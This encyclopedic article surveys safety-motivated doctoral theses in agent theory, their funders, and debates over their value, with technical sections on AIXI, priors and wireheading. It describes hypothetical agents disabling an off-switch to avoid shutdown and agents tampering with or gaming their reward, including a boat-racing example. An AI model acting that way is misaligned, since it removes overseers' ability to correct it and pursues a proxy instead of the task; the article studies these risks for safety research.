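# Doctoral theses on safety-motivated agent theory in computer science departments

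## Which theses are meant and the concepts they use

Since about 2014, a few doctoral students at the Australian National University (ANU), Oxford, the University of California, Berkeley, and Carnegie Mellon have written dissertations on agent theory because they worried about the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. Agent theory is the mathematical study of how an ideal decision-maker would choose, learn and interact with other decision-makers. Most of the work consists of definitions and theorems, with occasional experiments to illustrate them.

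The safety worry that motivates these theses predates them. Burden recounts in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (2023) that in the 2000s writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom began to picture a future AI as a rational agent that maximises expected value, and to ask what such an agent would do. One answer was that almost any goal would give it a reason to keep itself running and to resist changes to that goal. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide audience, and more researchers and funding followed.

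Ryan Carey's doctorate is an example of how the worry could reach a university department. In 2019 Carey and Tom Everitt, who had just finished a doctorate at ANU, were discussing causal models at Bostrom's institute in Oxford when they realised that these models might bear on problems in AI safety. Carey then enrolled for a doctorate in statistics at Oxford, with a supervisor who knew causal models well and a grant from the funder Open Philanthropy. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), Carey's thesis, opens with the concern that advanced AI systems might move beyond their programmers' control. The question and the money came from outside the department, which provided the supervisor, the examination and the degree.

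A subject can enter a department by that route in several ways, and some count for more than others. The student needs an advisor, who may adopt the question or merely tolerate it. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike thanks Marcus Hutter of ANU, who had invented the theory the thesis is about, for supporting "my (unusual) endeavors". Carey thanks a supervisor who allowed "the freedom to work on all kinds of projects", which is generous but doesn't show that the supervisor shared Carey's concern.

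Examiners who pass a thesis accept it as competent work in their field, without necessarily accepting its premise about dangerous machines. Pieter Abbeel and Ken Goldberg, both known for robotics, sat on the Berkeley committee for Hadfield-Menell's *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Kobi Gal and Giuseppe De Giacomo examined Fox's *Causality and Strategic Reasoning* (2024) at Oxford.

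The same caution applies to publication. The bibliography site ML Anthology lists twelve papers by Caspar Oesterheld of Carnegie Mellon (*Oesterheld, Caspar*), several of them at AAAI, IJCAI and ICML, which are major AI and machine learning conferences. It lists seven by Michael Cohen of Oxford (*Cohen, Michael K*), at equally good venues. But one of Cohen's papers presents a faster method for Gaussian processes, a standard statistical tool for regression, and a reviewer could accept it without having an opinion about AI safety.

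The best evidence that the subject has lasted in a department is probably that later students choose it. Even then, the department may keep the mathematics but lose the safety motivation, or the student may leave and take both elsewhere.

### The institutes and funders

The acknowledgements pages often name the same few outside organisations. The oldest is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and which took its present name in 2012. Burden notes that it set out to build a safe advanced AI before it turned to studying the dangers of one. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study threats to humanity's survival and other large questions about its prospects; it closed in 2024. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, set up the Center for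 Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at Berkeley, in 2016. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit that campaigns about the risks of powerful technologies and funds research on them. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, but the theses that thank it use the old name.

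### Which theses count

A thesis belongs to the group if the author wrote it at one of the four universities, its subject falls within agent theory, and either the text or the author's public statements give the safety of advanced AI as a reason for the work. The last condition decides most cases and is also the easiest to dispute, because students have a reason to leave out the safety concern if they expect sceptical examiners, or to include it if they hope for money from a safety funder.

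Some theses are clearly motivated by safety. The abstract of Cohen's *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (2023) begins with the claim that sufficiently advanced learning machines would probably have both the incentive and the ability to interfere with their own reward, "with catastrophic consequences". Everitt's thesis is titled *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence*, and while still a student Everitt wrote a survey of the field, *AGI Safety Literature Review*, with two ANU colleagues, Lea and Hutter. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a machine that could handle any intellectual task.) Hadfield-Menell's concerns are broader. The abstract lists loss of control as a more distant worry alongside the harm that biased systems already do, and more of the introduction is about recommendation systems that promote addictive or extremist content than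 about any future machine.

Leike's thesis is the hardest to classify. Leike writes that it is about strong AI, meaning a machine that surpasses people in every area, but the abstract is about how an agent should explore and when an agent counts as optimal. Safety appears in neither the abstract nor the keywords. In the acknowledgements, Leike thanks MIRI for making it possible to run research workshops, MIRI and FHI for travel money, and fellow students for encouragement to read *Less Wrong*, the web forum that Yudkowsky started. The travel money is weak evidence of a safety motive, because Google DeepMind gave some too. The workshops are better evidence, since a student who organises them under MIRI's name has presumably taken an interest in MIRI's purpose. But this is still weaker than a stated reason, so the thesis counts only as a borderline case.

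Catt's *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by a later student of Hutter's, is borderline for nearly the opposite reason. It lists "AGI safety" as a keyword, and its last technical chapter is about an agent that explores safely by following a human mentor. But its thesis statement is about how to build artificial general intelligence, and claims that universal AI, Hutter's theory of an ideal agent, offers a realistic path to it. Fox's thesis narrowly meets the condition. Fox presents the design of safe AI as one of several applications, along with the analysis of economic policy, but also thanks a group of colleagues for their "shared belief" that causality and game theory can contribute to AI safety.

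The evidence for Oesterheld comes from public statements. The Future of Life Institute's page *Caspar Oesterheld* says that most of his work concerns the safety of future interactions between AI agents with conflicting objectives. His advisor, Conitzer, gives a similar reason in the institute's *Vincent Conitzer*, where he warns that AI systems that stubbornly pursue their own objectives may reach outcomes far worse for everyone than if they had cooperated.

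| Author | University and department | Year | Advisor | Subject | Safety motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | ANU, computer science | 2016 | Marcus Hutter | Limits of Hutter's ideal agent | Borderline |
| Everitt | ANU, computer science | 2018 | Marcus Hutter | Agents that corrupt their own reward | Stated |
| Hadfield-Menell | Berkeley, computer science | 2021 | Stuart Russell, Anca Dragan | Machines that must learn a person's goal | Stated |
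| Catt | ANU, School of Computing | 2022 | Marcus Hutter, Joel Veness | Foundations of universal AI | Borderline |
| Cohen | Oxford, engineering science | 2023 | Michael Osborne | Pessimistic agents that avoid novel harms | Stated |
| Fox | Oxford, computer science | 2024 | Alessandro Abate, Michael Wooldridge | Causal models of games | Stated, as one use among several |
| Carey | Oxford, statistics | 2024 | Robin Evans | What an agent has reason to influence | Stated |
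| Oesterheld | Carnegie Mellon, computer science | By 2026 | Vincent Conitzer | Cooperation between programs that read each other | Stated in public |

Two of the three Oxford theses come from outside computer science, so they are weaker evidence about what computer scientists there were willing to take on. The date for Oesterheld's thesis is approximate because the sources differ on whether he has finished his PhD. Filan introduced him as a PhD student in a February 2026 interview, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, while *Caspar Oesterheld*, his profile on the site of the research mentoring programme MATS, lists the degree as completed.

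The list excludes Emanuel Tewolde's unfinished thesis because he gives no safety motive on his 2024 academic home page, *Emanuel Tewolde*. He describes himself there as a second-year student of Conitzer's who wants AI and people to reach better outcomes in strategic interactions. That is agent theory, and it may turn out to continue Oesterheld's subject.

### Expected utility

Nearly all of these theses assume an agent that maximises expected utility. A utility is a number that says how good an outcome is by the agent's lights. The expected utility of an action *a* is the average over its possible outcomes *o*, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

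EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Suppose a machine assigns utility 10 to finishing a task and 0 to being off, and there is a 30% chance that its overseer will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 = 7. If it disables the switch, which lowers its utility by 1, it gets 10 − 1 = 9, so it disables the switch. It does this because being switched off would prevent it from getting the 10, not because it fears death or bears the overseer ill will. Carey calls this kind of reason an instrumental control incentive.

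It is open to dispute how far such calculations about ideal maximisers apply to real machines, which may or may not come to resemble such maximisers. Burden points out that people, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously maximise any utility function, so intelligence does not seem to require it. However, the usual ways of training AI systems do push them towards a high score on some numerical measure.

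### Reinforcement learning and reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. Leike describes this as a loop in which the agent chooses an action at each step and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. The agent does not know how the environment works or what the goal is, and has to work out what to do from the rewards. It tries to maximise the total reward over time, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 2 three steps from now is worth 2 × 0.9³ ≈ 1.46, so the agent chooses it over a reward of 1 now. With γ = 0.7, the later reward is worth only about 0.69, so the agent takes the 1 now.

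The agent must also decide when to exploit what it knows and when to explore. Exploring gives up reward in the short term and can lead the agent into a trap it can't escape. Traps matter for safety because a method that learns by making every mistake once is useless where a single mistake is fatal.

Reward is a proxy for the task, so an agent can sometimes get reward without doing the task. In a video game, for example, the reward is usually the change in the score, which an agent can increase by playing well. But an agent that found a way to write to the computer memory where the score is stored could get more reward without playing at all. Gaining reward by interfering with the process that supplies it is called wireheading or reward tampering. Everitt and Cohen both wrote about it at length.

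### Bayesian priors

An agent that does not know its environment needs some starting opinion. A Bayesian prior is a set of probabilities that the agent gives to the possibilities before it sees any evidence, and it then multiplies each one by how well that possibility predicted what happened. Say a coin is either fair or two-headed, with a prior of 1% on two-headed. Seven heads in a row have a chance of 1 in 128 if the coin is fair and are certain if it is two-headed. The updated probability that it is two-headed is

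0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/128) ≈ 56%.

Someone who began at 1 in 10,000 would have reached only about 1.3% on the same evidence. A starting probability of zero would stay at zero, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. A prior must therefore give some positive probability to what is actually the case, a requirement game theorists call a "grain of truth". This requirement is hard to meet when you are predicting another agent that is also predicting you.

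Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, has a prior over every environment that a computer program could generate. A program *n* bits long gets a weight of roughly 2⁻ⁿ, which is about a thousandth for 10 bits and a millionth for 20, so simple environments start out more likely than complicated ones. AIXI then picks the actions with the highest expected reward under that prior. No computer can run AIXI, and Leike showed that an unlucky choice of prior can make it misbehave drastically.

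### Nash equilibrium

When there are several agents, the best choice for one may depend on what the others choose. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice.

Oesterheld describes a compact version of the prisoner's dilemma in the interview with Filan. Each of two players can either take 1 for themselves or give 3 to the other, and each cares only about their own total. If both give, each gets 3, but either could get 4 by switching to taking, so this is not an equilibrium. If both take, each gets 1, and a player who switched to giving would get nothing. This is the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer that both give.

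The result changes if the players submit computer programs that can read each other's code. If both submit a program that gives to an exact copy of itself and takes from everyone else, mutual giving is stable, because a player who submits anything different gets at most 1 instead of 3. An equilibrium in this game of submitted programs is called a program equilibrium. However, Oesterheld says in the same interview that one extra space in the code would break the arrangement.

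### Causal and evidential decision theory

Expected utility doesn't settle what it means for an outcome to be likely *given* an action. This doesn't matter in most situations, and the standard case where it does is Newcomb's problem, which dates from 1969. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put two boxes in front of you, one transparent and one opaque. You can take the opaque box alone or take both. The transparent box holds $1,000. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both.

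In evidential decision theory, your choice counts as evidence about what is in the opaque box. If you take only that box, the million is 99% likely to be there, and your expected payoff is $990,000. If you take both boxes, the million is 1% likely to be there, and your expected payoff is $11,000. Taking one box is therefore the better choice under this theory.

Causal decision theory ranks choices only by their effects. The predictor has already acted, so your choice can't change what is in the boxes. If the chance that the million is there is *p*, taking one box is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. Under this theory, you should therefore take both. Both answers are awkward to defend, because people who take both boxes mostly get only $1,000, while those who take one always give up $1,000 they could have had.

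The problem seems less artificial for programs than for people, who rarely face predictors this good. Suppose two copies of the same program face the dilemma above, where each can take 1 or give the other 3. Both copies will make the same choice. An evidential reasoner gives, because it gets 3 if both give and only 1 if both take. A causal reasoner takes, because its choice has no effect on the other copy's. Oesterheld remarks to Filan that it is hard to say how alike two people are, even brothers, whereas it is perfectly normal to have several copies of one program.

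Causal and evidential decision theory have enough rivals that Oesterheld compiled *A comprehensive list of decision theories* (2017), which includes unpublished proposals. By then, Everitt had co-written a paper at ANU that extends both theories to agents who make a sequence of decisions. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Tom Everitt, MSc* lists it with two others on wireheading and self-modification.

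## Three views of what the theses achieved

A passed thesis shows that a department accepted a student's work on a safety question, but people can disagree about what the work achieved. On the entry view, a thesis is the best way to bring the subject into computer science, because it turns a vague worry into definitions and theorems that examiners can check and later students can extend. On the departure view, the theses mainly trained people who left for AI companies and nonprofits, leaving little of the subject in the departments. On the alteration view, the subject stayed, but only after students had reshaped it into ordinary game theory, causal inference or preference learning, the study of how a machine can infer people's preferences from their choices.

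Few people have argued in print about these theses. Many have written about whether someone who worries about AI should do a PhD, and funders have explained why they pay for PhDs. Each of the three views below draws on that writing. Where no one has argued a step in print, it is reconstructed from the record.

### The thesis as a way in

The worry that a machine might resist being switched off is hard to examine when stated informally. In a formal model, there is a definite answer to whether an agent has what Carey calls an instrumental control incentive, and an examiner can check it. A later student can drop an assumption and see whether the result still holds. This part of the case is a reconstruction, since the published defenders of doctorates talk more about researchers and institutions than about theorems.

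The institutional part of this view clearly has supporters. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* gives the funder's reasons for backing CHAI in 2016. One was that a well-funded centre at a major university would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning and AI. The funder also expected the centre to make it easier for researchers to learn about the topic and perhaps move into it.

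*More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (Gleave, 2024) makes a similar case from the student's side. Gleave, who did a PhD at Berkeley and founded the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that the pressure to publish teaches students to write for machine learning researchers as well as readers of *Less Wrong*, which helps them influence other people's work and build a consensus that safety matters. In *Deliberate Grad School* (2015), Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had joined MIRI, similarly recommended teaching calculus as practice at winning over an uninterested audience, a skill he considered useful for presenting safety research.

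The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours thinks that most theoretical jobs below the level of project leader are probably in academia, and gives PhD students as its example. Its *AI safety technical research* also suggests that mathematically minded beginners try the assignment at the end of a lecture by Cohen, whom it describes as an Oxford graduate student. So at least one thesis author has given newcomers a problem to work on, though here they would find it through a careers site rather than a department.

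The late acceptance of safety research is a difficulty for the entry view. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told the news outlet Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment, the effort to make AI act on human values, as "very fringe". Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, from late 2025, reports that safety is now a very popular topic in computer science departments, but links the change to the idea of transformative AI becoming more mainstream. If that is the cause, the departments would probably have accepted safety research without the theses.

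### The thesis as training for people who leave

Gleave's main argument for the PhD is that students get frequent feedback from a mentor. Testing an idea can easily take six months, but an experienced mentor can often see at once that it is a dead end. A student who brings an idea every week for five years gets a couple of hundred verdicts, while someone working alone might get ten. The aim is to become a research lead, a term Gleave takes from Rohin Shah for someone who comes up with research ideas, chooses among them and decides how to respond to the results. Shah writes in *FAQ* (2021) that research leads typically have a PhD in AI or something similar, although several do not. 80,000 Hours calls the degree "practically the default" for research leads.

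None of this requires the research lead to stay at a university, or the thesis to be about safety. In 80,000 Hours' *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (2018), Leike, who had finished at ANU two years earlier and was by then at DeepMind, tells listeners to publish before applying for a PhD, find a supervisor with a lot of time, meet future colleagues at the top conferences and "get yourself hired". Leike adds that DeepMind's safety team would love to hire people with machine learning PhDs, or equivalent experience, and "just get them to work on AI safety". On this plan, researchers could train at a university and take up safety questions after joining the company.

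Some funders also chose students more for who they were than for where they studied. According to a grant description reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *AI Scholarships*, Open Philanthropy supported two students in 2018 as part of an effort to grow technical AI safety through "value-aligned and qualified early-career researchers".

The Future of Life Institute considers it a net negative for humanity when a fellow joins a company that is racing to build AGI and does not push for strong binding regulation, even if the fellow joins a safety team. It names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Under the terms in its *Technical PhD Fellowships*, fellows who join such a company within two years of the fellowship must give half their gross pay, including stock, to charity. The condition suggests that the institute expects more than a few fellows to be tempted by these jobs.

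Transformer comes closest to stating the departure view in full. It reports that companies and nonprofits increasingly do the safety research, and that the average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. But it covers safety research in general, and its point that universities cannot afford the computing power for frontier models applies much less to agent theory, which mainly produces proofs. Even *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, written by someone who quit a doctorate in AI safety in Germany, accepts that computing power matters less in the more theoretical areas.

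Departures are also weak evidence by themselves, because most people with doctorates leave the department that trained them, and a graduate who leaves may keep working on the same problem elsewhere. People who care about the subject have more reason to worry about graduates who drop it. Critch raises a related concern in *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers*, objecting to sending people who care about safety into work on making AI more capable. Critch makes an exception for very junior researchers who use general AI research to build their skills.

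### The thesis as an altered subject

A doctoral student has to find an advisor, satisfy examiners and publish in places where reviewers have their own idea of a good problem. Each step favors the version of the research question closest to an established field. After a few years, the concern about safety may appear only in the introduction, while the theorems address questions that game theorists or statisticians were already asking. This criticism of the theses is a reconstruction, but several parts of it have been published.

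Critch suggests that a student who can't write a thesis directly on safety consider "a related more popular topic", make useful connections, and learn about safety in their spare time. Critch explains that a topic is often valuable because few people work on it, but for the same reason it may not be fashionable enough to win the student a good postdoctoral job. Critch turned down such a job and later thought that deciding against that path earlier might have made the PhD more valuable.

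*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* complains that academics often react to an idea by asking whether it would make a publishable and popular paper. Gleave, who argues the other side, concedes much of this, saying that a PhD trains people to predict whether a project will work but does "very little" to help them judge whether the result matters for safety, unless others in the programme care about that question.

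Funders have differed in how closely they watch for this. Open Philanthropy gave the 2022 class of its AI fellowship a "broad mandate" to consider which research would be most valuable. Catherine, who works on its technical AI programme, wrote in a forum reply that its fellows are mostly not early-career "AI safety" researchers. The Future of Life Institute is stricter. It accepts formal methods for analysing advanced AI, so far as they help to predict or prevent a catastrophe, but not work that merely makes AI systems more competent. One of its examples of such excluded work is building agents that can optimise objectives in environments they only partly observe. This closely resembles Hutter's universal AI, so a student of that theory would need to show a plan for applying it to safety.

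Researchers could avoid altering the subject by staying out of universities. *The role of academia in AI safety*, a forum post, gives a second-hand account that the early safety community relied on MIRI and independent researchers because it thought academia was not ready. Nate Soares of MIRI, in a reply collected in *All of So8res's Comments + Replies*, reports that Open Philanthropy doubted that MIRI's "agent foundations" agenda, its mathematical research on idealised agents, would be useful for alignment. Yet Open Philanthropy funded Carey's doctorate, perhaps because it found the university's version of such questions easier to support, or because Carey's project was better. MIRI closed the agent foundations team in 2024, according to *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) by Abram Demski, who lost his job there.

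The best reply to the alteration view is that a problem often has to change before anyone can solve it. A theorem about what an agent has reason to influence applies to both a dangerous machine and an advertising system, whatever the author had in mind. 80,000 Hours notes that a lot of relevant academic work isn't labelled as safety research. The label is also weak evidence of a researcher's motives. Transformer quotes two academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who in 2024 explained why some of their colleagues had embraced mechanistic interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks, by observing that "students need advisors" and "funders need grant recipients".

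### Whether the years are well spent

How much a thesis achieved also depends on what its author would have done with the time. Gleave estimates that becoming a research lead takes around five years, and grants that this looks unattractive to someone who expects transformative AI within five. If it is ten years away, about five would still remain for research. A commenter objected that "within ten years" could mean next year as well as "in about ten years". Another replied that research need not be useful in every possible future, and that if a PhD made someone's research three times as good, doing it for half as long might still be better.

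A little arithmetic shows what this reply depends on. Suppose a PhD takes five years, produces nothing useful along the way, and multiplies the value of each later year of work by *m*. If transformative AI arrives in *T* years, starting work at once is worth *T*, and doing the PhD first is worth *m*(*T* − 5), or nothing if *T* is below 5. The PhD comes out ahead when

*T* > 5*m* / (*m* − 1)

With *m* = 3, that is 7.5 years. With *m* = 1.5, it is 15.

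If *T* is equally likely to be 2 or 12, starting at once is worth 7 on average. With *m* = 3, the PhD is worth either nothing or 21, which averages 10.5, so it is the better choice. If *T* were certain to be 7, the PhD would be worth 6 and starting at once would be worth 7. The commenter's uncertainty can therefore favour the PhD. But this result depends on *m* = 3, which was assumed rather than measured. With *m* = 1.5, the PhD is worth only 5.25 on average, less than starting at once.

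80,000 Hours argues that the five years of a PhD can be productive. Students can do useful research during them, people in any job spend the first couple of years learning, and a student who learns that timelines are shorter than expected can drop out. It concludes that the decision to do a PhD doesn't depend much on when transformative AI arrives, which it thinks could plausibly be by the end of the 2030s. Its adviser Alex Lawsen reaches the same conclusion in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, but adds that if transformative AI comes soon, it will probably be because scaling up something like today's best systems was enough, and those systems are harder to work on in academia. This caveat seems important here, and theorems about ideal agents may also apply less to those systems.

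Doubts about doing a doctorate are easy to find. Oesterheld, late in his doctorate, agreed with "pretty much everything" in a forum post about the problems of PhDs and wished more people would read it before deciding whether to do one. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research nonprofit, told the publication *Transformer* that people who expect AGI to take off within two years may feel they can't stand around writing. In *Why a PhD in AI Now?* (2026), a developer leaving a comfortable job for a doctorate at Mila, the Montreal AI institute, quotes a friend's worry about arriving "10 years late to the party".

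A commenter on *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI* goes further and suspects that AI will soon be able to do the PhD they have spent years on. If so, getting research ideas to work, which Gleave thinks a PhD teaches well, would become a less valuable skill. Judging what matters for safety would still be worth learning, though Gleave thinks a PhD mostly doesn't teach it.

Students are still applying for PhD fellowships in cooperative AI, a field close to Oesterheld's. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 240 applications, up 35% on the year before, for 14 places. The foundation is taking applications for 2027 until 20 December 2026, according to its *2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship*. The Future of Life Institute took no applications in the fall of 2026 while it reconsidered its programme's direction.

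### The questions on which the views part

1. Did the safety question survive translation into a thesis problem? It did if the technical chapters contain definitions that nobody would have needed without the worry, such as a formal account of an agent corrupting its own reward. If the theorems would read the same with the introduction removed, that favours the alteration view.

2. Did the question come from the department or from outside? An advisor's earlier papers on the problem would point to the department. Forum posts, institute workshops or an outside grant that came before the student enrolled would point the other way. An outside origin doesn't refute the entry view, since a subject that enters must come from somewhere, but it would count against it if outsiders were still supplying all the questions years later.

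3. Did graduates keep the subject? Later papers on the same problem would show that they did, whoever employed them. If those papers come from companies and nonprofits while the old department publishes nothing, the departure view gains. If the graduates moved on to unrelated work, the training may have been good for them and of little use to the subject.

4. Did the department continue it? New theses on the same safety problem, after the original advisor or grant had gone, would favour the entry view. Theses with the mathematics alone would favour the alteration view, and no new theses at all the departure view.

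5. Would the work have happened without the thesis? If an author had the main result before enrolling, or produced it with colleagues at an institute or company, the thesis probably added little. A proof that relied on the advisor's expertise, or on years of freedom that no employer would have given, counts in its favour. The author of *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* adds a consideration about numbers: a safety-minded student may take a place that would have gone to someone uninterested in safety, while a safety organisation would simply have hired another safety-minded person. Nobody can observe what the students would have done otherwise, so the nearest available comparison is with people who worked on the same problems without a doctorate.

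## Australian National University: universal agents and wireheading

Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 and had written a book and many papers about it by the time Leike and Everitt began their doctorates at ANU. They therefore joined an established research programme, whereas Carey brought a question to Oxford from outside. Much of their work concerned ways that agents can fail. Leike proved that AIXI can perform very poorly, and Everitt studied how a capable agent might end up pursuing its reward signal instead of its task.

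### How AIXI chooses

A policy is a rule that tells an agent which action to take after any history of actions, observations and rewards. AIXI follows the policy π that gives the highest value of

Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν)

The sum runs over every environment ν in AIXI's prior. Each environment has weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of its shortest program. V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward of policy π in ν, on a scale from 0 to 1.

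Suppose there were only two possible environments, with shortest programs of 3 and 5 bits and therefore weights of 1/8 and 1/32. A policy that earns 0.5 in the simpler environment and nothing in the other scores 0.0625. A policy that earns 0.2 in the simpler one and a perfect 1 in the other scores about 0.056, so AIXI chooses the first policy. As the agent acts, it drops the environments that conflict with what it has seen and maximises weighted reward over the rest.

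Hutter and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed the same sum as a measure of intelligence. By that measure AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible, but only because both are defined by the same formula.

The weights also depend on the choice of programming language, which the formula doesn't show, because the language affects how long each program is. The theory represents this choice as a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching languages changes each length by at most a fixed number of bits. This matters fairly little for an agent that only predicts, because the theory limits how many errors it makes on any sequence that a program could generate. Leike argues that with unlimited computing power, learning is easy but acting is not. A predictor sees the right answer after every mistake, but an agent that wrongly rejects an action never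 finds out what it would have led to.

### The dogmatic prior

Imagine an agent with a safe habit, such as staying in one room, that earns 0.3. Its prior gives a probability of 0.9 to worlds where any departure from the habit brings zero reward forever. The remaining 0.1 goes to ordinary worlds, where the best alternative earns 1. Leaving the room is then worth

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1

which is less than 0.3, so the agent stays. More experience doesn't help. The punishing worlds and the ordinary ones look exactly the same to an agent that never leaves, so each observation supports both equally. After a million steps the probabilities are still 0.9 and 0.1.

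Leike calls this a dogmatic prior and shows how to build one for any habit that a computer could follow. Each environment gets a copy that behaves identically while the agent keeps to the habit but gives no reward once it departs. The copies receive 1 − ε of the total weight, where ε can be as small as you like, and the originals keep ε. Departing is then worth at most ε, so AIXI with this prior keeps to the habit as long as the habit's value exceeds ε. In the example, the agent would depart if the habit's value fell to 0.05.

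The new prior still gives every computable environment some positive weight, as the theory requires. The ranking of agents by intelligence therefore depends on the prior too. Any computable policy, even doing nothing, scores close to the maximum under some prior, and an AIXI agent that uses one prior can score close to the minimum under another. Leike concludes that AIXI is a "relative theory of intelligence".

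A different prior disables AIXItl, Hutter's computable approximation to AIXI. AIXItl runs only programs that come with a proof that they don't overestimate their future reward. Leike constructs a programming language in which any such proof would also show that the proof system is consistent. Gödel proved that a system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so AIXItl never finds a program it is allowed to run.

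Nobody would choose these priors on purpose, and the theorems don't show that a natural choice would go equally wrong. Leike also reports a result by Laurent Orseau that is harder to dismiss because it holds for any prior. Orseau proved that no Bayesian agent of this kind learns to act optimally in every computable environment. The agent eventually stops exploring because it judges its current strategy good enough and expects further exploration to lose more reward than it gains, so it misses any later change in the environment.

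### Why Pareto optimality doesn't help

Hutter showed in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so Hutter's result is no reason to prefer AIXI to other policies.

The proof is short for deterministic policies. Suppose policy B does at least as well as policy A in every environment, and better in at least one. Then the two must choose different actions after some history. We can then build an environment that reproduces this history and gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes A's action, and 0 forever otherwise. A does better than B in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if the policies aren't, because its program only has to store a finite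 history and one action.

Leike's results left AIXI with no known guarantee that was both nontrivial and independent of the prior. Pareto optimality is trivial in this setting because even a robot that always walks into the nearest wall is Pareto optimal.

### Thompson sampling and its price

Leike's solution is Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. Then it updates its probabilities and draws again. It has to act on each draw long enough to see most of the reward that matters to it, since it may otherwise miss a reward that comes late.

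If we group the punishing worlds in the room example into one possibility and the ordinary worlds into another, each draw has a 10% chance of picking the ordinary world, which makes the agent leave. The chance that the agent is still in the room is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, after 20 draws and below 1% after 44. If the world is ordinary, one unpunished departure rules out the punishing world, and the agent then earns 1.

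Leike proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal, meaning that its expected reward approaches the best possible over time. This holds in every environment in the class, provided the prior gives each one some weight.

But if the punishing world is the real one, the agent still leaves the room and loses everything. Asymptotic optimality does not count this as a failure, because it compares the agent with the best policy *from its present position*, and once the agent is in the trap, even the best policy earns nothing. Regret is a stricter measure that counts the total reward an agent loses compared with the best policy in hindsight. To show that regret grows more slowly than time, Leike has to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes, which is not true of the accidents that worry people most.

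### Agents that have to predict each other

AIXI considers only computable environments, but AIXI itself is incomputable, so it does not consider any world that contains a second AIXI. This is a case of the grain of truth problem, which earlier work had solved only for small classes of policies.

Leike's thesis solves the problem for a very large class, using work with Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein of MIRI. Their tool is a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. For example, you can ask it whether a given program outputs 1 with probability above one half.

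A program can create a paradox by asking the oracle whether the program itself is more likely than not to output 1, then doing the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answers yes, the program outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. A reflective oracle avoids this by answering at random in such borderline cases. It answers yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 half the time. Because the probability is then exactly one half, neither answer is an error.

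Leike uses the oracle to construct a class that contains all computable policies and also the policies that are optimal for agents who are uncertain about which member of the class they face. Such agents can learn to predict each other, but a dogmatic prior can still keep an agent from ever trying a better action. Agents that use Thompson sampling, however, converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium even if they start out not knowing the game. In this equilibrium, no agent could gain more than a small amount by changing its policy.

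No computer could run the oracle exactly, but Leike shows that it is limit computable. This means there is a procedure whose guesses eventually settle on the right answers, though you could never be sure that they had.

### True and observed reward

The biography for a seminar talk by Everitt (2022) describes Everitt's 2018 thesis, *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence*, as the first PhD thesis "fully focused on AGI safety". Everitt probably wrote this description. It is true of the theses discussed here, since Leike's is earlier but mainly about optimality, and the others came later. An earlier thesis from elsewhere may also qualify, depending largely on how strictly one reads "fully".

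The thesis draws on papers that Everitt wrote at ANU, several with colleagues at DeepMind. Of these, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) is the most directly about wireheading. It separates the true reward, which reflects what the designers want, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. A corruption function determines how the observed reward depends on the true reward in each state of the world.

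One of their examples is an agent that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained on a boat-racing game. It circled a small lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race. Their other examples are hypothetical. A household robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and registers as maximum reward, and a more capable agent might deliberately take over the reward channel. In each case the observed reward is high and the true reward is low. Collecting more data from the same channel would correct random noise but does not correct this error.

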